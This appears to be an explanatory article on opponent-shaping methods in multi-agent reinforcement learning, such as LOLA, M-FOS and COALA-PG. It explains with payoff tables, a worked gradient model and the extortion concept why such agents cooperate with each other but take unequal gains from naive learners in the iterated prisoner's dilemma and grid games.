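# Why opponent-shaping agents cooperate with each other and exploit naive learners

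## What is opponent shaping, and what game are the results about?

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error while interacting with each other. An agent using these methods chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on how the other player learns. Two such agents often come to cooperate on equal terms, even though each seeks only its own reward. Against a simpler learner, the same self-interest tends to produce an unequal outcome, in which both players do better than if neither cooperated but the simpler learner makes most of the concessions.

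Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced LOLA in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, and believed it was the first opponent-shaping method. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found in one set of experiments that opponent-shaping agents cooperate with each other and exploit naive learners. They added that researchers did not yet understand well why two equally capable agents of this type should cooperate. Both groups worked mainly with the same small game.

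### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. In the version Foerster and colleagues use, each player gets -1 if both cooperate and -2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets -3. The payoffs are negative because they stood for prison sentences in the original story about two prisoners. Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's payoff by 1, from -1 to 0 or from -3 to -2. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a single round, the only one is mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

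Repetition changes this because each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. A discount factor, written γ, makes each round count γ times as much as the round before it. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96, so a payoff 17 rounds away counts about half as much as a payoff now. An agent's return is the discounted sum of its payoffs. Multiplying the return by 1 − γ puts it on the scale of a single round, where each player gets -1 if both always cooperate and -2 if both always defect.

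Permanent defection by both players is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, because cooperating against someone who always defects lowers a player's payoff by 1 in that round and gains nothing in later rounds.

Mutual tit-for-tat is also an equilibrium. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. If you defect once against a tit-for-tat player, you gain 1 now. The other player defects in the next round, which lowers your payoff by 2, or by 1.92 after discounting with γ at 0.96. The defection has no later effect, because tit-for-tat depends only on the last move. Each defection therefore loses you 0.92 overall, and defecting is a net loss for any γ above one half. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate with each other, so each earns -1 per round.

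Mutual defection and mutual tit-for-tat are only two of infinitely many equilibria in the infinitely repeated game. Equilibrium analysis alone does not determine which one a pair of learning agents will reach. Meulemans and colleagues stress that this matters because mutual defection leaves both players strictly worse off than mutual tit-for-tat, yet neither player can gain by abandoning it alone. Some experiments approximate the infinite game with a long finite one. For example, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 rounds.

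### A policy as five probabilities

A policy gives the probability that an agent takes each action, given what it has seen. Much of this literature restricts agents to memory-one policies, which depend only on the previous round. Five numbers fully describe such a policy. They are the agent's probability of cooperating in the first round and its probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round (CC, CD, DC or DD, with the agent's own move written first).

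Tit-for-tat has an opening probability of cooperating of 1, followed by 1, 0, 1, 0. Permanent defection is five zeros. Most policies lie between such extremes, so a learning agent can shift from one kind of behaviour to another in small steps.

The restriction is less severe than it looks. Foerster and colleagues justify it with a 2012 result by William Press and Freeman Dyson, who proved that a player with a good memory-one strategy can in effect force the whole game to be played as a memory-one game. The restriction also lets researchers study the learning rule without sampling noise. Given each player's five numbers, the sequence of outcomes is a Markov chain (a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one), so each player's return can be calculated exactly with algebra, without simulating play. The agents that Weis and colleagues train instead read the entire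 history of a game, though they also play against memory-one players during training.

### Cooperation as a gift

The four payoffs have a simple structure. Start from -2. A player who cooperates pays 1, and the other player receives 2. Write a1 = 1 if player 1 cooperates and 0 if it defects, and a2 likewise for player 2. Player 1's payoff is then -2 + 2·a2 − a1, which reproduces every cell:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | −2 + 2·a2 − a1 | Payoff to player 1 |
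|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | −2 + 2 − 1 | −1 |
| cooperates | defects | −2 + 0 − 1 | −3 |
| defects | cooperates | −2 + 2 − 0 | 0 |
| defects | defects | −2 + 0 − 0 | −2 |

Biologists study this structure under the name of the donation game. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, point out its main convenience: over a long run, payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates, and the timing drops out. If player 1 cooperates in a fraction s1 of rounds and player 2 in a fraction s2, then

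player 1's average payoff = −2 + 2·s2 − s1,

and player 2's is the same with the labels exchanged. Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of 3·(s2 − s1) in player 1's favour. Whoever cooperates less earns more, by three times the difference in cooperation rates. Against tit-for-tat the two rates are equal in the long run, and so are the payoffs.

The same formula gives the payoffs of an unequal bargain. If player 2 always cooperates while player 1 cooperates half the time, player 1 averages -0.5 and player 2 averages -2, which is what player 2 would get under mutual defection. If player 1 cooperates less than half the time, player 2 does worse than if both had defected.

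Meulemans and colleagues, and later Weis and colleagues, use payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, -1 for the lone cooperator, 2 for the lone defector and 0 for mutual defection. This is the same game with 2 added to every payoff, which doesn't change the players' preferences or learning gradients. Per-round averages on their scale are therefore 2 higher than on the scale used here, so their 0.5 is -1.5 here.

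### What a naive learner does

At the start of training an agent's policy is usually random. Learning consists of changing the policy's numbers, its parameters, so as to raise the return. The standard method is the gradient step. One works out how the return would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, then moves all of them a little in the direction that raises the return fastest. If θ1 and θ2 stand for the two players' parameters and V1 for player 1's return, the step is

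θ1 ← θ1 + δ · ∇<sub>θ1</sub> V1(θ1, θ2),

where δ is a small number that sets the size of the step and ∇<sub>θ1</sub> denotes the gradient with respect to player 1's own parameters. Player 2's parameters appear in the formula, since player 1's return depends on them, but the calculation holds them fixed.

An agent that learns in this way is called a naive learner. "Naive" describes only that assumption, not the agent's size or skill. In one experiment, Meulemans and colleagues gave naive learners the same neural network design as the more far-sighted agents, but limited their memory to the current game. The assumption is false whenever the other player is also learning, because each learning step by one player changes the problem the other is solving.

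Two naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting. In 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, such pairs averaged -1.98 per round, almost exactly what both would get by always defecting. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) also describes unconditional mutual defection as the typical result for naive learners.

The additive formula helps explain why. Suppose a co-player reacts only to the learner's last move. Let r, its contingency, be its probability of cooperating after the learner cooperated minus its probability of cooperating after the learner defected. Tit-for-tat has a contingency of 1, and a player that ignores the other's moves has a contingency of 0. One more cooperative move lowers the learner's payoff by 1 and raises by r the probability that the co-player cooperates in the next round, which would give the learner 2.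 Ignoring the slight discount, cooperation increases the learner's expected total payoff only if 2r is greater than 1, that is, if r is above one half.

Few random policies are this responsive. If each of the co-player's two probabilities is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, r exceeds one half in only one case out of eight. Otherwise, the learner's gradient points towards less cooperation. The co-player is in the same position, so it too becomes less cooperative after every outcome, and its responsiveness tends to shrink. Once both players defect in nearly every round, the outcomes CC, CD and DC hardly occur. The probabilities of cooperating after them then have almost no effect on the return, so the gradient hardly changes them and both learners remain at a bad equilibrium.

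This slide is a tendency that depends on the payoffs and the starting point. LaPorte and colleagues followed the payoff gradient from 6,561 evenly spaced memory-one policies in an infinitely repeated game where the gift is worth ten times its cost. They model a population in which everyone plays nearly the same policy, which is equivalent to two naive learners with identical starts. By the argument above, a contingency of only one tenth is enough to make cooperation worthwhile in that game, but at about half of the starting policies the gradient at first lowered all four cooperation probabilities. Of all the paths, 1,835 ended in full cooperation and 1,375 in full defection, while most of the rest stopped at other edges of the policy space. In the game used here, the gift is worth only twice its cost, so cooperation requires a larger contingency.

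The role of the starting point is shown more directly by a variant of the game in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), where players can simulate one another before they act. Naive learners normally learned to defect, but pairs cooperated at high levels at first if they began close to a conditionally cooperative policy, with about a 95 per cent chance of cooperating in response to cooperation and a 5 per cent chance in response to defection.

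### What a shaper does differently

An agent's behaviour can change a co-player's next move, because the co-player's current policy depends on what the co-player observes. It can also change which policy the co-player learns. A naive learner's gradient includes the first effect but not the second.

If a co-player currently cooperates half the time whatever happens, a naive learner has no reason to cooperate with it, and the naive learner's gradient leads to constant defection. But the co-player is also learning. If an agent rewarded its cooperation and punished its defection, the co-player's next gradient step would make it more cooperative, and each additional cooperative move would be worth 2 to the agent. The naive learner's gradient leaves out this benefit of reciprocating.

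An opponent-shaping agent, or shaper (also called a learning-aware agent), takes that value into account. In LOLA, the agent predicts the naive gradient step that the co-player would take next and adjusts its own policy to raise the return it would get after that step. The agent also accounts for how changes to its own policy would change the co-player's step, which makes this shaping rather than prediction alone. Foerster and colleagues contrast LOLA with an earlier method by Zhang and Lesser, which also predicted the co-player's next parameters but treated that prediction as fixed and learned a best response to it.

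Both Weis and colleagues and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) divide later methods into two groups. One group follows LOLA and differentiates through the co-player's learning step, computing how that step varies with the agent's own parameters. This requires an assumption about the co-player's learning rule, normally that the co-player is naive. When two such agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. LOLA also considers only the immediate effect on the co-player's learning.

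The other group treats the co-player's whole course of learning as one long game. In M-FOS, by Lu and colleagues, each move in this game is the choice of a policy for an entire repeated prisoner's dilemma, after which the co-player updates its own policy. Their matrix-game experiments ran for 100 of these updates. The agent maximises its total return over all of them, so it can accept a poor result early on if that leads the co-player to a policy that gives the agent a higher return later. The agent doesn't need the derivative of the co-player's learning rule, but the experimenter has to assign the roles in advance, with one player that learns quickly and naively and another that learns slowly from watching it.

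As Foerster and colleagues note, the word "opponent" in all these names is used for convenience and does not imply a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two payoffs add up to −4 + a1 + a2, so every cooperative move by either player raises the total by 1. The players share an interest in more cooperation, but each would rather the other did the cooperating.

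## What do shapers earn against each other and against naive learners?

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two shapers usually earn close to -1 each per round, the payoff for constant mutual cooperation, and two naive learners earn close to -2 each. Payoffs vary far more when a shaper plays a naive learner. A LOLA agent and its naive partner both earn between -2 and -1, while some later shapers earn more than -1 and their naive partners earn less than -2.

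Foerster and colleagues published the first such scores in 2017, and Lu and colleagues reran LOLA in 2022 alongside their own method, M-FOS. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) studied long but finite games, where agents must estimate their returns from sampled play instead of calculating them. They compared M-FOS with an earlier method, Good Shepherd, and their new algorithm, Shaper. Good Shepherd keeps one policy throughout the co-player's learning, while Shaper uses a single neural network that remembers earlier games and can adjust its play as the co-player changes.

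The payoffs also determine how often each player cooperated. Write u1 and u2 for the two average payoffs with 2 added. Solving the payoff formulas for the cooperation rates gives

s1 = (u1 + 2·u2) / 3 and s2 = (2·u1 + u2) / 3.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoff to 1 | Payoff to 2 | 1 cooperates (calculated) | 2 cooperates (calculated) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive | naive | -1.99 | -1.99 | 1% | 1% | Foerster and colleagues |
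| LOLA | LOLA | -1.04 | -1.04 | 96% | 96% | Foerster and colleagues |
| LOLA | naive | -1.28 | -1.54 | 55% | 63% | Foerster and colleagues |
| LOLA | naive | -1.30 | -1.52 | 55% | 63% | Lu and colleagues |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | -1.01 | -1.01 | 99% | 99% | Lu and colleagues |
| M-FOS (trained by gradient) | naive | -0.51 | -2.14 | 40% | 95% | Lu and colleagues |
| M-FOS (trained by genetic algorithm) | naive | -0.745 | -1.69 | 63% | 94% | Lu and colleagues |
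| M-FOS | naive | -0.6 | -2.3 | 27% | 83% | Khan and colleagues |
| Good Shepherd | naive | -1.0 | -1.3 | 80% | 90% | Khan and colleagues |
| Shaper | naive | -0.1 | -2.8 | 10% | 100% | Khan and colleagues |
| COALA-PG | M-FOS | -1.15 (converted) | -1.15 (converted) | 85% | 85% | Meulemans and colleagues |

Papers in this field often say that a shaper "exploits" a naive learner, and the word can stand for three separate facts:

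- The shaper earns more than its partner.
- The shaper earns more than mutual cooperation would have given it, which here means more than -1.
- The partner ends up worse off than it would have been with another naive learner, which here means below about -2.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper that earns more than -1 always earns more than its partner, because the two payoffs never add up to more than -2. A shaper can also earn more than its partner while earning -1 or less. The partner earns less than -2 only if it cooperates more than twice as often as the shaper.

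### LOLA

Both players in the experiment by Foerster and colleagues calculated their gradients exactly, and the LOLA agent had access to the other player's parameters. LOLA scored 0.26 more per round than its naive partner, but its own score of -1.28 was worse than the -1 of mutual cooperation. The naive learner also did better than the -1.99 it would have earned with another naive learner. In their conclusion, Foerster and colleagues call LOLA "a way to exploit a naive learner", but their scores support this only in the sense that LOLA earned more than its partner.

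The same scores show that each player does better with LOLA, whatever the other one uses. Switching from naive learning to LOLA raises a player's payoff from -1.99 to -1.28 against a naive learner, and from -1.54 to -1.04 against a LOLA agent. At this level of foresight, a LOLA agent also does better with another LOLA agent (-1.04) than with a naive learner (-1.28).

In a separate set of 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged -1.06, and 81.0 per cent of their play was consistent with tit-for-tat. Pairs of naive learners scored 20.8 per cent on the same measure while defecting almost all the time, so a low score doesn't indicate much reciprocity. When the agents estimated their gradients from sampled games, the noise weakened the cooperation between LOLA agents but didn't remove it. Their tit-for-tat score dropped to 66.4 per cent and their average payoff to -1.17, while two naive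 learners still averaged -1.98.

Foerster and colleagues also entered LOLA in a round-robin tournament against several older learning algorithms, including two forms of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent can win such a tournament without earning more than the payoff for mutual cooperation, because its rivals can lower their own averages by doing badly against each other.

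### Shapers that plan over many updates

M-FOS was the first method in this line of work to score above -1. Lu and colleagues report that it did so against every opponent except another M-FOS agent, and that no other method they tested scored above -1 against any opponent. In their main result against a naive learner, M-FOS scored -0.51 and the learner scored -2.14, which meets all three meanings of "exploits". M-FOS cooperated in about 40 per cent of rounds and the naive learner in about 95 per cent.

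How much M-FOS harmed its partner depended on the training method. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* used two methods, ran each experiment ten times, and reported the better result for M-FOS in its main comparison. That result came from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used gradient-based algorithm. The other method was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and mutates the best-scoring networks. The M-FOS agent trained with the genetic algorithm still earned more than -1, but its naive partner averaged -1.69, which is better than the -1.98 that naive learners earned against each other.

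The naive learner's score of -2.14 is below the -2 that any player can guarantee itself by always defecting. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the naive learner not finding its best response in a single gradient step. In their illustrated run, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating often. It then switched back and forth between outright defection and a policy that still rewarded cooperation, but on unequal terms. After each switch to defection, the naive learner kept cooperating for a while because its policy had adapted to the earlier terms. M-FOS still averaged -0.71 against a learner that could work out its best response before each game.

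Lu and colleagues suggest that longer foresight explains the difference between LOLA and M-FOS. But M-FOS also gets more practice. A LOLA agent learns during the same run as its partner, whereas an M-FOS agent first trains over many complete runs against freshly initialised partners, which gives it experience that the naive learner lacks. For this reason, Meulemans and colleagues chose not to match their own shaper against LOLA, expecting that it would extort LOLA much as it extorts a naive learner.

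One baseline helps separate these explanations. Lu and colleagues built an agent called M-MAML that also trains on many complete runs and maximises its return over all 100 updates. But it chooses only its starting policy and then follows its own naive gradient. Against a naive learner, it earned -1.25 and its partner earned -1.28. Practice and a long horizon were therefore not enough to beat mutual cooperation in this setting. M-FOS could also choose a new policy after each of its partner's updates, and its best results relied on this.

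Results in the finite games are similar. In the tests by Khan and colleagues, Good Shepherd could not change its policy while its partner learned. It earned -1.0, no more than it would from mutual cooperation, and its partner earned -1.3, far more than the -2.0 that two naive learners earn. M-FOS and Shaper could both adapt while the partner learned, and both pushed the partner's score below -2. Shaper's result was the most unequal, with -0.1 for Shaper and -2.8 for its partner. Given the game's payoffs, these scores imply that the naive learner cooperated in nearly every round and Shaper in about one round in ten. Each score is an average over 20 randomly initialised partners.

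Khan and colleagues also tested Shaper against a naive learner whose updates they stopped after two games. Shaper averaged -0.8 and the partner -2.0. Without its memory of earlier games, Shaper averaged -1.25 and the partner -1.75. The full Shaper changed its play once the partner stopped learning, but the version without that memory did not.

### The Coin Game

The Coin Game, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced in 2017, requires players to cooperate through a series of moves, rather than a single move as in a matrix game. A red player and a blue player move around a small grid (3 by 3 in the version used for M-FOS) where red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour. If both take every coin they can reach,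 each scores 0 on average.

Foerster and colleagues only paired agents of the same type in this game. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. That figure fell to around 60 per cent when each LOLA agent had to estimate the other's parameters from its behaviour.

Lu and colleagues also tested a mixed pair, with a PPO agent as the naive learner. Two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each, and two PPO agents scored 4.25 each. When M-FOS played PPO, M-FOS scored 44.26 and PPO scored -24.62. M-FOS thus earned more than twice as much against a naive learner as against another M-FOS agent, while the naive learner scored almost 29 points less than it did against another naive learner. The mixed pair's combined score was 19.64, which is higher than the 8.50 of two PPO agents but less than half the 41.12 of two M-FOS agents.

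Khan and colleagues later questioned what such scores measure. They found that a well-trained agent could pick up every coin before an untrained partner reached any, which kept the partner from learning. A low score for the naive learner might therefore reflect a difference in skill rather than any effect on what it learned. Good Shepherd, which had no memory of past moves, also did about as well as Shaper in their version of the game. They attribute this to the grid, where the current positions of players and coins often reveal who has just defected.

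Skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The PPO agent in the M-FOS experiment took a growing share of its own coins as it learned, which is what a shaper would want. Khan and colleagues also trained new naive learners against an opponent that had already completed naive training. Those learners averaged -0.3 per episode, compared with -3.35 against Shaper.

In a more demanding grid game, naive learners gained from having a shaper as a partner. The game is called "IPD in the Matrix", and players in it collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one player fires a beam at another, both receive prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and the mix of coins that each one holds sets its probability of cooperating. Khan and colleagues report the following rewards per episode, averaged over 100 runs:

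| Agent | Its reward | Naive partner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| naive | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| M-FOS (trained by reinforcement learning) | 7.42 | 7.28 |
| M-FOS (trained by evolution) | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 24.35 |
| Shaper | 22.44 | 21.49 |

Naive learners that faced Shaper, Good Shepherd or the M-FOS agent trained by evolution earned about four times what they would have earned with another naive learner. The M-FOS agent trained by reinforcement learning raised its partner's reward by only about a third. With Good Shepherd and the evolved M-FOS agent, the naive learner earned more than the shaper. Shaper first picked up nearly all the coins, particularly the "defect" coins, which left its partner with mostly "cooperate" coins. The partner then received rewards while holding this cooperative mix and learned to prefer it.

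### Shapers that don't know whom they face

In the experiments so far, the shaper either trained for one kind of partner or could read the partner's parameters. Meulemans and colleagues removed both advantages. Their method, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), trains a neural network that reads its full history of play with a partner across many games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a history covered 20 games of 10 rounds each, and a naive partner updated its policy after every game. They trained four COALA-PG agents in a group where three quarters of the partners were naive learners and the rest were other COALA-PG agents. Each agent had to work out which kind of partner it had met from the partner's play alone.

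The trained COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners. When they trained against naive learners alone, they defected little in the early games and exploited the partner's cooperation towards the end, much as in the M-FOS run. Meulemans and colleagues show these results as curves averaged over five runs, but they give exact scores for COALA-PG agents paired with agents they had trained by the M-FOS gradient rule. The outcome was mostly cooperative and nearly equal, with the COALA-PG agents averaging 0.850 and the M-FOS agents 0.853 on the paper's scale, or about -1.15 each after conversion.

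They then used CleanUp-lite, a two-player game about maintaining a shared resource. One side of the grid is a river and the other is an orchard. Players earn 1 point for each apple they pick and nothing for removing dirt from the river. Dirt keeps appearing, and each patch lowers the chance of a new apple by a third, so no new apples grow once there are three patches. Each player would therefore prefer to pick apples while the other cleans. A player can also "zap" a nearby opponent, which usually freezes it for five time steps.

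Naive learners did considerably more of the cleaning than the COALA-PG agents they played with. They also zapped less, the river was cleaner and more apples grew. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as exploitation, but the naive learners earned more than they did against agents trained by the baseline methods. The difference in cleaning time between the two players was also smaller than in the baseline pairs. The baseline methods were also attempts at learning-aware training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the naive learners would have earned even more with other naive learners.

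In CleanUp-lite, COALA-PG agents playing each other divided the cleaning more fairly and earned more than pairs of baseline agents. They also zapped less often than agents did in games that mixed COALA-PG agents with naive learners.

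## What does the shaping gradient reward, and why does a naive learner get the smaller share?

A shaper gains when its co-player cooperates more, so it learns policies that reward the co-player for cooperating. Its update rule doesn't require that reward to be large. A naive learner becomes more cooperative as soon as cooperating earns it slightly more than defecting, so the shaper can keep most of the benefit. LOLA's update rule shows both effects most clearly because it has a separate term for each.

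### The LOLA update

A naive learner adjusts θ1 to raise V1(θ1, θ2), while a LOLA agent adjusts it to raise

V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2),

where Δθ2 is the naive learning step that it expects from the co-player, whose return is V2:

Δθ2 = η · ∇<sub>θ2</sub> V2(θ1, θ2).

The look-ahead rate η is the assumed size of the co-player's step. It may differ from the co-player's actual learning rate, as Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) point out in *COLA*. V2 depends on both policies, so a change in θ1 also changes Δθ2.

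Foerster and colleagues simplify this objective with a first-order expansion, which treats V1 as a straight line over the short distance of one step:

V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2) ≈ V1(θ1, θ2) + (Δθ2)ᵀ ∇<sub>θ2</sub> V1(θ1, θ2).

To find the best direction for θ1, one differentiates the right-hand side with respect to θ1. The last part is a product in which both factors depend on θ1, so the product rule turns it into two terms. With the gradient of V1 itself, that makes three:

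| Term | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Own-payoff term | ∇<sub>θ1</sub> V1 | The effect of θ1 on the agent's return, with the co-player held fixed |
| Shaping term | η · (∇<sub>θ2</sub> V1)ᵀ ∇<sub>θ1</sub>∇<sub>θ2</sub> V2 | The benefit to the agent of changing the co-player's learning step |
| Prediction term | η · (∇<sub>θ2</sub> V2)ᵀ ∇<sub>θ1</sub>∇<sub>θ2</sub> V1 | The effect of facing the co-player's updated policy instead of its present one |

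The original LOLA drops the prediction term, because Foerster and colleagues wanted to concentrate on shaping. They left the effect of including it to later work. Their update is therefore

θ1 ← θ1 + δ · [ ∇<sub>θ1</sub> V1 + η · (∇<sub>θ2</sub> V1)ᵀ ∇<sub>θ1</sub>∇<sub>θ2</sub> V2 ].

The shaping term multiplies two quantities. The first, ∇<sub>θ2</sub> V1, gives the changes in the co-player's policy that would benefit the shaper. The second, the mixed second derivative of V2, gives the effect of the shaper's policy on the co-player's gradient. Their product pushes the shaper towards policies that lead the co-player, as it follows the gradient of its own return, to change its policy in ways that benefit the shaper.

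V2 enters this rule only through its mixed derivative, which measures how the co-player's incentives respond to the shaper, so the co-player's welfare is not a goal of the rule. If the co-player also had to pay a fine of 100 in every round, whatever either player did, its return would fall but LOLA's update would not change.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an article about M-FOS, also says that agents across this whole family of methods optimise only their own goals, without any agreed compromise between the players. When M-FOS agents instead maximised the average reward of all players, they led every partner in the test to full mutual cooperation. The same method could therefore produce either extortion or an equal outcome, depending on the objective.

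Predicting the co-player's next step isn't enough to produce cooperation. Zhang and Lesser's earlier method, which Willi and colleagues call LookAhead, has the own-payoff and prediction terms but no shaping term. Willi and colleagues prove that the series expansion of another algorithm, competitive gradient descent, gives LookAhead and its higher-order versions. In their experiments, competitive gradient descent converged to mutual defection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

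When agents can't calculate these derivatives exactly, Foerster and colleagues estimate the mixed derivative from sampled games. For each player, they find the parameter change that would have made its moves more likely. They then multiply the two players' changes and weight the result by the co-player's payoffs. This estimate is correct on average, but Lu and colleagues warn that estimates of second-order derivatives are typically noisy and can make learning unstable.

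### A small model of a shaper and a naive learner

None of the papers uses the following model, which serves only to illustrate the rule. The naive learner cooperates with probability y whatever happens. The shaper cooperates with probability p after the learner cooperated and with probability q after it defected, so its contingency is r = p − q. Over a long game the learner cooperates in a fraction y of rounds and the shaper in a fraction q + r·y. The payoff formulas for the prisoner's dilemma then give

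V1 = −2 + 2y − (q + r·y) for the shaper, and

V2 = −2 + 2q + (2r − 1)·y for the learner.

The learner's gradient is the slope of V2 in y, which is 2r − 1. The learner learns to cooperate if r is above one half and to defect if r is below one half, regardless of the size of V2.

The shaper's update requires five slopes. Raising p by a small amount costs the shaper y times that amount, because it must cooperate more often after the learner's cooperative moves. Raising q costs it 1 − y times the amount. An increase in y is worth 2 − r to the shaper, which receives 2 for each additional cooperative move and gives back r on average. Finally, the learner's gradient rises by 2 for each unit of p and falls by 2 for each unit of q. Putting these into LOLA's rule, and leaving out the common step size δ, gives

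- change in p: −y + 2η(2 − r)
- change in q: −(1 − y) − 2η(2 − r)

In both lines the own-payoff term comes first and the shaping term second. Since r is never more than 1, the shaping term always raises p and lowers q, pushing the shaper towards tit-for-tat. The own-payoff term lowers both. It lowers p because the learner's y does not react within a game, so the shaper loses 1 immediately each time it returns a favour, and any benefit comes only after the learner's next update.

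Suppose p, q and y all start at 0.5 and η is 0.4. If the shaper were naive, both of its updates would be −0.5 and it would drift towards constant defection. With the shaping term, the update is +1.1 for p and −2.1 for q. The learner's gradient starts at −1, since r is zero. If p, q and y each move by one tenth of their update at each step, y falls to 0.36 after two steps. By then r is above one half, so y starts to rise. It reaches 1 after 11 steps, when p is about 0.96. The shaper's own-payoff term is now stronger than its shaping term, so p slowly declines to 0.75.

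The same formulas show how a shaper can leave constant defection. If p, q and y are all zero, the update for p is 4η, which is positive, while q stays at zero, so the shaper first learns to reward cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues found a similar result in the full game. They calculated the gradient for an agent that always defects and whose partners include naive learners. After they excluded changes that would make a probability negative, the only nonzero component was for the probability of cooperating after the agent had defected and its partner had cooperated.

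### How the gains divide

Once the learner always cooperates, y is 1 and q is 0. The update for p is then −1 + 2η(2 − p), which is zero at

p = 2 − 1/(2η).

This value lies between 1/2 and 1 when η is between 1/3 and 1/2. At η = 0.4, p stays at 0.75, so the shaper earns −2 + 2 − 0.75 = −0.75 and the learner earns −2 + 1.5 − 1 = −1.5. If η is 0.5 or more, the shaping term is strong enough to keep p at 1, and both players earn −1.

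| Look-ahead rate η | p | y | Shaper's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | -1.10 | -2.00 |
| 0.35 | 0.57 | 1 | -0.57 | -1.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 1 | -0.75 | -1.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.89 | 1 | -0.89 | -1.22 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 1 | -1.00 | -1.00 |

If η is below 1/3, the shaping term can't keep p above 1/2 while the learner always cooperates. The only resting point is then p = 1/2 and y = 3η, and the players may circle it instead of settling there. At that point the learner earns -2, the same as under mutual defection, and the shaper takes the entire gain.

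A higher look-ahead rate η leaves the learner better off in this model because the shaper puts more weight on influencing the next step and less on its own present payoff. It doesn't make the shaper look further ahead, since LOLA accounts for only one learning step however large η is.

The learner gets the smaller share because its gradient treats p as fixed. Suppose η is 0.4 and the learner held its cooperation at 80 per cent. The own-payoff term for p would then be only −0.8, and p would rise to 1. Both players would earn −1.2, so the learner would gain 0.3 by holding back. A naive learner can't discover this because its gradient includes the benefit of cooperating more at the present value of p, but not the effect of its own policy on the p that the shaper learns. The shaper's update does include the corresponding effect on the learner, and this difference produces the unequal split.

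The original LOLA leaves out the prediction term, which would reduce the learner's share, at least in this model. The term adds −η(2r − 1) to the update for p, because a learner that is about to cooperate more often will collect the shaper's rewards more often. At full cooperation, p then settles at (5 − 1/η)/4. With η at 0.4, p is 0.625, which leaves the shaper with −0.625 and the learner with −1.75. The shaper reciprocates fully only if η is at least 1. An agent with only the own-payoff and prediction terms would never reciprocate, since its update for p is minus the predicted value of y.

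The numbers depend on several simplifications:

- The model treats probabilities as the parameters themselves. When y is already 1, the shaping term still counts the benefit of raising it further, which is impossible. Meulemans and colleagues store each probability as its log-odds, so that it can approach 1 without reaching it. If the model's learner did the same, the shaping term would carry an additional factor of [y(1 − y)]². This is about 0.06 when y is 0.5 and 0.008 when y is 0.9. The signs of the terms would not change, but the shaper would have less and less reason to reward a learner that was already cooperative, and the thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 would no longer apply.
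- The shaper ignores its own last move. No policy in the model can teach the learner faster than tit-for-tat, since no contingency exceeds 1. In the full game, Meulemans and colleagues found a learned policy that shaped a naive learner faster than tit-for-tat over 20 learning steps.
- The learner cannot reciprocate, so the model doesn't cover two players that both respond to each other's moves.

Against a naive learner, the LOLA agent scored -1.28 and its partner scored -1.54. These are gains of 0.72 and 0.46 over mutual defection, so the LOLA agent gained about 1.6 times as much. The direction agrees with the model, but these scores are averages, so the split could have been the same in every run or equal in some runs and very unequal in others.

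### Extortion

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that simple strategies can force an unfair division of the rewards in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which researchers had generally assumed was impossible. A player using these strategies, now known as zero-determinant strategies, can fix the other player's score, whatever that player does, or enforce a linear relation between the two scores that favours itself. In the second case, a player that merely evolves towards higher payoffs does best by accepting the unfair division.

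The second kind is extortion. Let u1 and u2 be the two players' average gains over mutual defection. An extortionate strategy ensures that

u1 = χ · u2,

where χ is the extortion factor. As *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* puts the definition, the extortioner's long-term payoff rises by χ whenever the co-player's rises by one unit, with χ at least 1. The co-player can increase its own payoff only by increasing the extortioner's payoff χ times as much. If χ is 1, the gains are equal.

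The shaper in the small model is an exact case of this. With q at zero, it cooperates only after the co-player cooperated, and then with probability p. In the long run it therefore cooperates p times as often as the co-player, whatever strategy the co-player uses. Substituting s1 = p·s2 into the payoff formulas gives

u1 = (2 − p)·s2 and u2 = (2p − 1)·s2,

so χ = (2 − p)/(2p − 1). At p = 0.75 the factor is 2.5, which matches the payoffs of -0.75 and -1.5: the shaper gains 1.25 and the learner 0.5. If p is 1, the strategy is tit-for-tat and the factor is 1. As p falls towards one half, the factor grows without limit. The co-player still does best by always cooperating, because u2 increases with s2 for any p above one half.

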